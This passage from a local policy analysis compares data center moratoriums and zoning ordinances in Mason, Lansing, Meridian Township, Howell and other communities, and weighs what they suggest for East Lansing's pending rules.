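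Mason was back under its existing industrial zoning, which the city considered less restrictive, and its moratorium had ended when the council adopted the new rules. East Lansing can avoid this by keeping its moratorium in place until 17 March, even if it adopts an ordinance earlier. If opponents then suspended the ordinance with a petition, the moratorium would still give the city some protection while it decided what to do. A council vote on 2 March, the latest date that works, would leave only 15 days before the moratorium ends.

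### What has happened in Mason since?

Mason wrote its rules to prepare for a data center developer, and by the time they were repealed, a hyperscale company was looking at land in or near the city. The site is about 400 acres in neighboring Vevay Township, but the project would use Mason's water and sewers.

In June the township board unanimously refused an agreement that would have transferred the land to Mason. The landowners then decided to seek annexation by the city, and Mason supported them, according to Roth (2026), in *Mason supports annexation of Vevay Township land for data center*. The State Boundary Commission makes the decision, which could take years.

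The developer agreed to follow the noise limits in the repealed ordinance. It also planned to use closed-loop cooling and less than 40,000 gallons of water a day, WKAR reported. Mason kept some leverage without its zoning rules because the developer needed the city's utilities and its support for annexation. But the city would need to put the developer's promises in a contract to be sure of enforcing them.

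Opponents also wrote their own rules. The council rejected their stricter zoning proposal on 1 June because, Whipple said, it had structural and legal problems. Two weeks later, the council unanimously adopted the residents' noise ordinance. Passing the ordinance directly, instead of sending it to the ballot, let the council amend it before it took effect. If voters had approved it, the council would have had to wait at least a year to amend it, according to WKAR.

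By September the city was less sure about the project and decided to examine whether it could refuse the land if the state approved the annexation (Roth, *Mason to examine whether it can decline annexation*, 2026). Whipple was also working with a group to rewrite the entire zoning ordinance. In October the city put off considering the rewrite until 2027, when new council members will be in office (Roth, *Mason postpones consideration of zoning rewrite until new City Council seated*, 2026).

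Some officials behind the original rules have had political trouble. Nelson (2026) reports in *Incumbent candidate eliminated in Mason City Council primary* that John Vercher, a councilmember who helped write the rules, lost in the August primary, while Schaffer advanced to the November ballot. The result alone doesn't show that data centers decided the race. The link is clearer for Councilmember Elaine Ferris, who faced a recall vote in November over her support for the ordinance. She said she had meant to protect the city from data centers.

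Bridge Michigan counted at least 28 officials in eight Michigan communities who had faced recall efforts over data centers, but Ferris was apparently the only one whose recall reached the November ballot. Opponents also collected signatures to recall Whipple. According to WKAR's *Recall effort continues against city of Mason mayor* (2026), the county clerk rejected their petition because its wording differed from the version the county had approved, and the opponents planned to try again for May 2027.

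Nearly a year after Mason announced its data center rules, the main one left was the noise ordinance. It came from a residents' petition, not from the city's work around its pause.

### Why did Lansing pause after its project had gone?

Lansing adopted a moratorium after a fight over a data center. The British company Deep Green wanted to build a 24-megawatt, $120 million data center on city parking lots downtown. It offered $1.4 million for the land and expected to pay the city about $800,000 a year in taxes, according to WKAR's *Lansing planners leave door open for controversial data center*.

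Deep Green also offered benefits that most data centers don't. It would have given its waste heat to the BWL's hot water system for free and donated $120,000 a year to a fund that helps people pay their utility bills. By April, the city's estimated income from the project had risen to nearly $2 million a year, according to WKAR's *Proposed data center won't move forward in Lansing as Deep Green withdraws* (2026).

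The higher estimate may include Lansing's share of BWL's electricity sales. If so, East Lansing shouldn't expect as much from a similar building.

Most of the nearly 40 residents at an early Planning Commission meeting strongly opposed the project. Others later suggested building housing on the site, but officials said the data center was the only active proposal. Steve Purchase of the regional carpenters' council argued that Deep Green's building was "appropriately sized" and no larger than data centers already operating in the area.

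Deep Green withdrew on 6 April, the day the City Council was due to vote on the rezoning and the land sale. The company gave no reason in its email to the city. Mayor Andy Schor, who had supported the project, said the land would remain empty parking lots. Tim Daman of the Lansing Regional Chamber of Commerce called the outcome "deeply disappointing".

Lansing could have stopped Deep Green without data center rules, because the company needed both a rezoning and the city's land. The moratorium was more useful against the next developer, who might buy a private industrial parcel and need neither.

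The council voted 7–1 in July to adopt the moratorium. It took effect two weeks later and lasts until 25 January 2027, Michigan Public reported.

The chamber compared a moratorium to "a closed sign on the front door of Michigan's capital city", according to FOX 47 News. The pipe trades union also objected that it would discourage growth. Councilmember Ryan Kost replied that Lansing was not sending businesses elsewhere because many communities around it had done the same, an argument that is convincing only while those communities keep their moratoriums.

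Jeremy Garza, the only councilmember to vote no, asked why the city was singling out data centers when other companies also cause problems with noise and water. It's a fair question, and a general noise ordinance like Mason's would cover noise from any of these companies. Councilmember Trini Pehlivanoglu answered that the city first needed a specific definition of a data center, and that she preferred "to not build the plane while I'm flying it".

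The rules that Councilmember Deyanira Nevarez Martinez proposed for Lansing would require case-by-case approval. Like the East Lansing workgroup's rules, they would also keep data centers out of commercial districts. Lansing's pause ends seven weeks before East Lansing's, so East Lansing may be able to see how Lansing's rules fare before voting on its own.

### Meridian Township's pause

Meridian Township had no pending data center proposals when its board adopted a pause in May. Supervisor Scott Hendrickson didn't think the township was the best place for a data center but wanted a "regulatory framework" in case a developer disagreed, according to Michigan Public's *Why one Michigan township just rejected data centers*. He thought data centers should face at least as much scrutiny as other projects that need a special use permit.

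It is unconfirmed whether Meridian Township's board extended its six-month pause or adopted rules before the pause expired in November. If it did neither, a developer could now apply there but not in East Lansing or Lansing.

### What has happened farther away?

The table shows how far several other communities had got by the latest reports.

| Community | Pause | State of the rules |
|---|---|---|
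| Groton, Connecticut | One year | Banned data centers above 12,500 square feet |
| Saginaw | None reported | Adopted 8–0 by early October 2026 |
| Howell | None reported | Introduced on 23 November 2026 |
| Lowell Township | Rejected by the board | Committee presented a draft on 16 November 2026 |
| Comstock Township | One year | Planning commission drafting rules in November 2026 |
| Portage | One year, perhaps longer | Adapting a model ordinance in September 2026 |
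| Chesapeake, Virginia | Eight months | Council did not adopt a proposal to allow data centers only in industrial districts |

Groton is the clearest case of a pause leading to a permanent rule, though its ban would be risky to copy in Michigan.

Saginaw, another Michigan city, passed data center rules without a divided council. Its ordinance requires developers to submit a good neighbor policy and reports on their water, electricity and gas use, according to *Michigan Data Centers* (Davidson, 2026).

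Comstock Township, near Kalamazoo, is in much the same position as East Lansing. It has no applications and is starting from sample ordinances. Its staff say the township must use the moratorium year to work on rules in good faith, according to Public Media Network's *Comstock Township Planning Commission Advances Data Center and Solar Ordinance Work* (2026).

Chesapeake's council voted unanimously to delay decisions on data centers rather than immediately adopt its planning commission's recommendation. But in WTKR's *Chesapeake City Council votes to pause any data center decisions*, the city attorney said some data centers there are allowed by right and never come before the council. A pause on council decisions alone would do little about those projects.

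Lowell Township's experience suggests that a community can write rules without a pause. Its board voted 5–2 against one in May, even though Microsoft was considering a $1 billion campus there, and then formed a committee to write an ordinance. Six months later the committee presented a draft of nearly 30 pages (Meyer, 2026, *Lowell Township leaders review proposed ordinance for potential data center developments*). East Lansing had not introduced a draft seven months into its pause.

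But Lowell Township took a greater risk while its committee worked, because its existing rules would have applied to any project that moved faster. Township officials also faced calls for a recall at the May meeting, and in June a county commission approved seven recall petitions against three of them, according to Meyer's *Effort to remove Lowell Township officials from office advances* (2026). Approval let opponents collect signatures but did not itself put a recall on the ballot.

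Howell's ordinance is the most useful comparison for East Lansing because Howell also had no applicant. Every project would go through a planned unit development process, in which the Planning Commission and the council both review a site-specific plan. After four public meetings on the ordinance, nobody spoke during public comment when the council introduced it. Mayor Nikolas Hertrich described it as stringent, but not so stringent that "we're going to get sued", according to WHMI's *High Resource Demand Facilities Ordinance Drafted In City Of Howell*.

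Howell's ordinance covers all "high resource demand facilities". The same approach in East Lansing would partly address Garza's complaint about singling out data centers. Howell also allows accessory data centers, which serve another use on the same site, in some business and office districts. A similar rule would keep East Lansing's ordinance from applying to hospital server rooms.

Howell's ten-acre minimum site size would not work on East Lansing's small industrial parcels. Even in Howell, a councilmember asked how many lots would qualify, and the city's planner acknowledged that opportunities were limited.

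### How much can these cases prove?

Mason, Lansing and Meridian Township are the closest comparisons because they are nearby and their residents follow much of the same local news. The other communities come from recent news reports and policy guides, so they can't show what usually happens after a pause. A council that quietly adopts rules gets less coverage than one facing a recall, so successful pauses are probably underrepresented.

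The cases also can't separate the effect of a pause from that of a controversial project. Communities where a developer wants to build have more reason to pause and are also more likely to have angry meetings. Many of the pauses are also less than a year old. A fair test would follow all the communities that paused in early 2026 for two or three years and compare them with similar ones that didn't.

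### Would strict rules have prevented the backlash?

Mason is the best test of Altmann's claim that strict requirements from the start would avoid a backlash. Some opponents did not want data centers there under any rules. "I don't want any data centers in Mason," resident Drew Bradford said after the Planning Commission's vote.

The petition's organizers, however, called the ordinance "dangerously inadequate" and wanted one with more protections. Residents later wrote a noise ordinance and a zoning proposal, which suggests that many of them would accept rules that were strict enough.

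Strict rules can prevent a referendum by satisfying only some opponents. Mason's petition had 155 more valid signatures than it needed, so it would have failed if a tougher ordinance had satisfied about one in five signers. Altmann's claim is therefore plausible for Mason, although nobody surveyed the signers about what they would have accepted.

East Lansing's approach differs from Mason's in several ways that could matter:

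- Data centers would need a special use permit, whereas Mason allowed them by right.
- The rules would apply to existing industrial zones, whereas Mason created a new district for large facilities.
- The proposed noise limits are stricter, especially at night and for low hums.
- The city has given itself a year to work on the rules. Mason went from announcing its rules to adopting them in under three months.

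The extra time may matter as much as the stricter numbers. Sarah Mills of the University of Michigan told Bridge Michigan that residents' concerns can intensify when they feel they were involved too late. But time helps only if the council is willing to change the draft. Mason held open houses and took written comments, yet its council voted down nearly all of Schaffer's amendments.

In other respects East Lansing looks a lot like Mason. It has received inquiries from companies, and Singh has made the same argument about tax revenue as Whipple. The workgroup's hyperscale class could also seem to invite hyperscale data centers, which is another reason for the council to consider dropping it.

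Lansing's experience suggests that strict rules may only postpone the backlash. Many residents there opposed Deep Green's data center even though it was fairly small, came with free heat and needed the council's approval. East Lansing could pass its ordinance without much protest, then face similar opposition when the first developer applies for a permit. It would then have less freedom to refuse than Lansing had.
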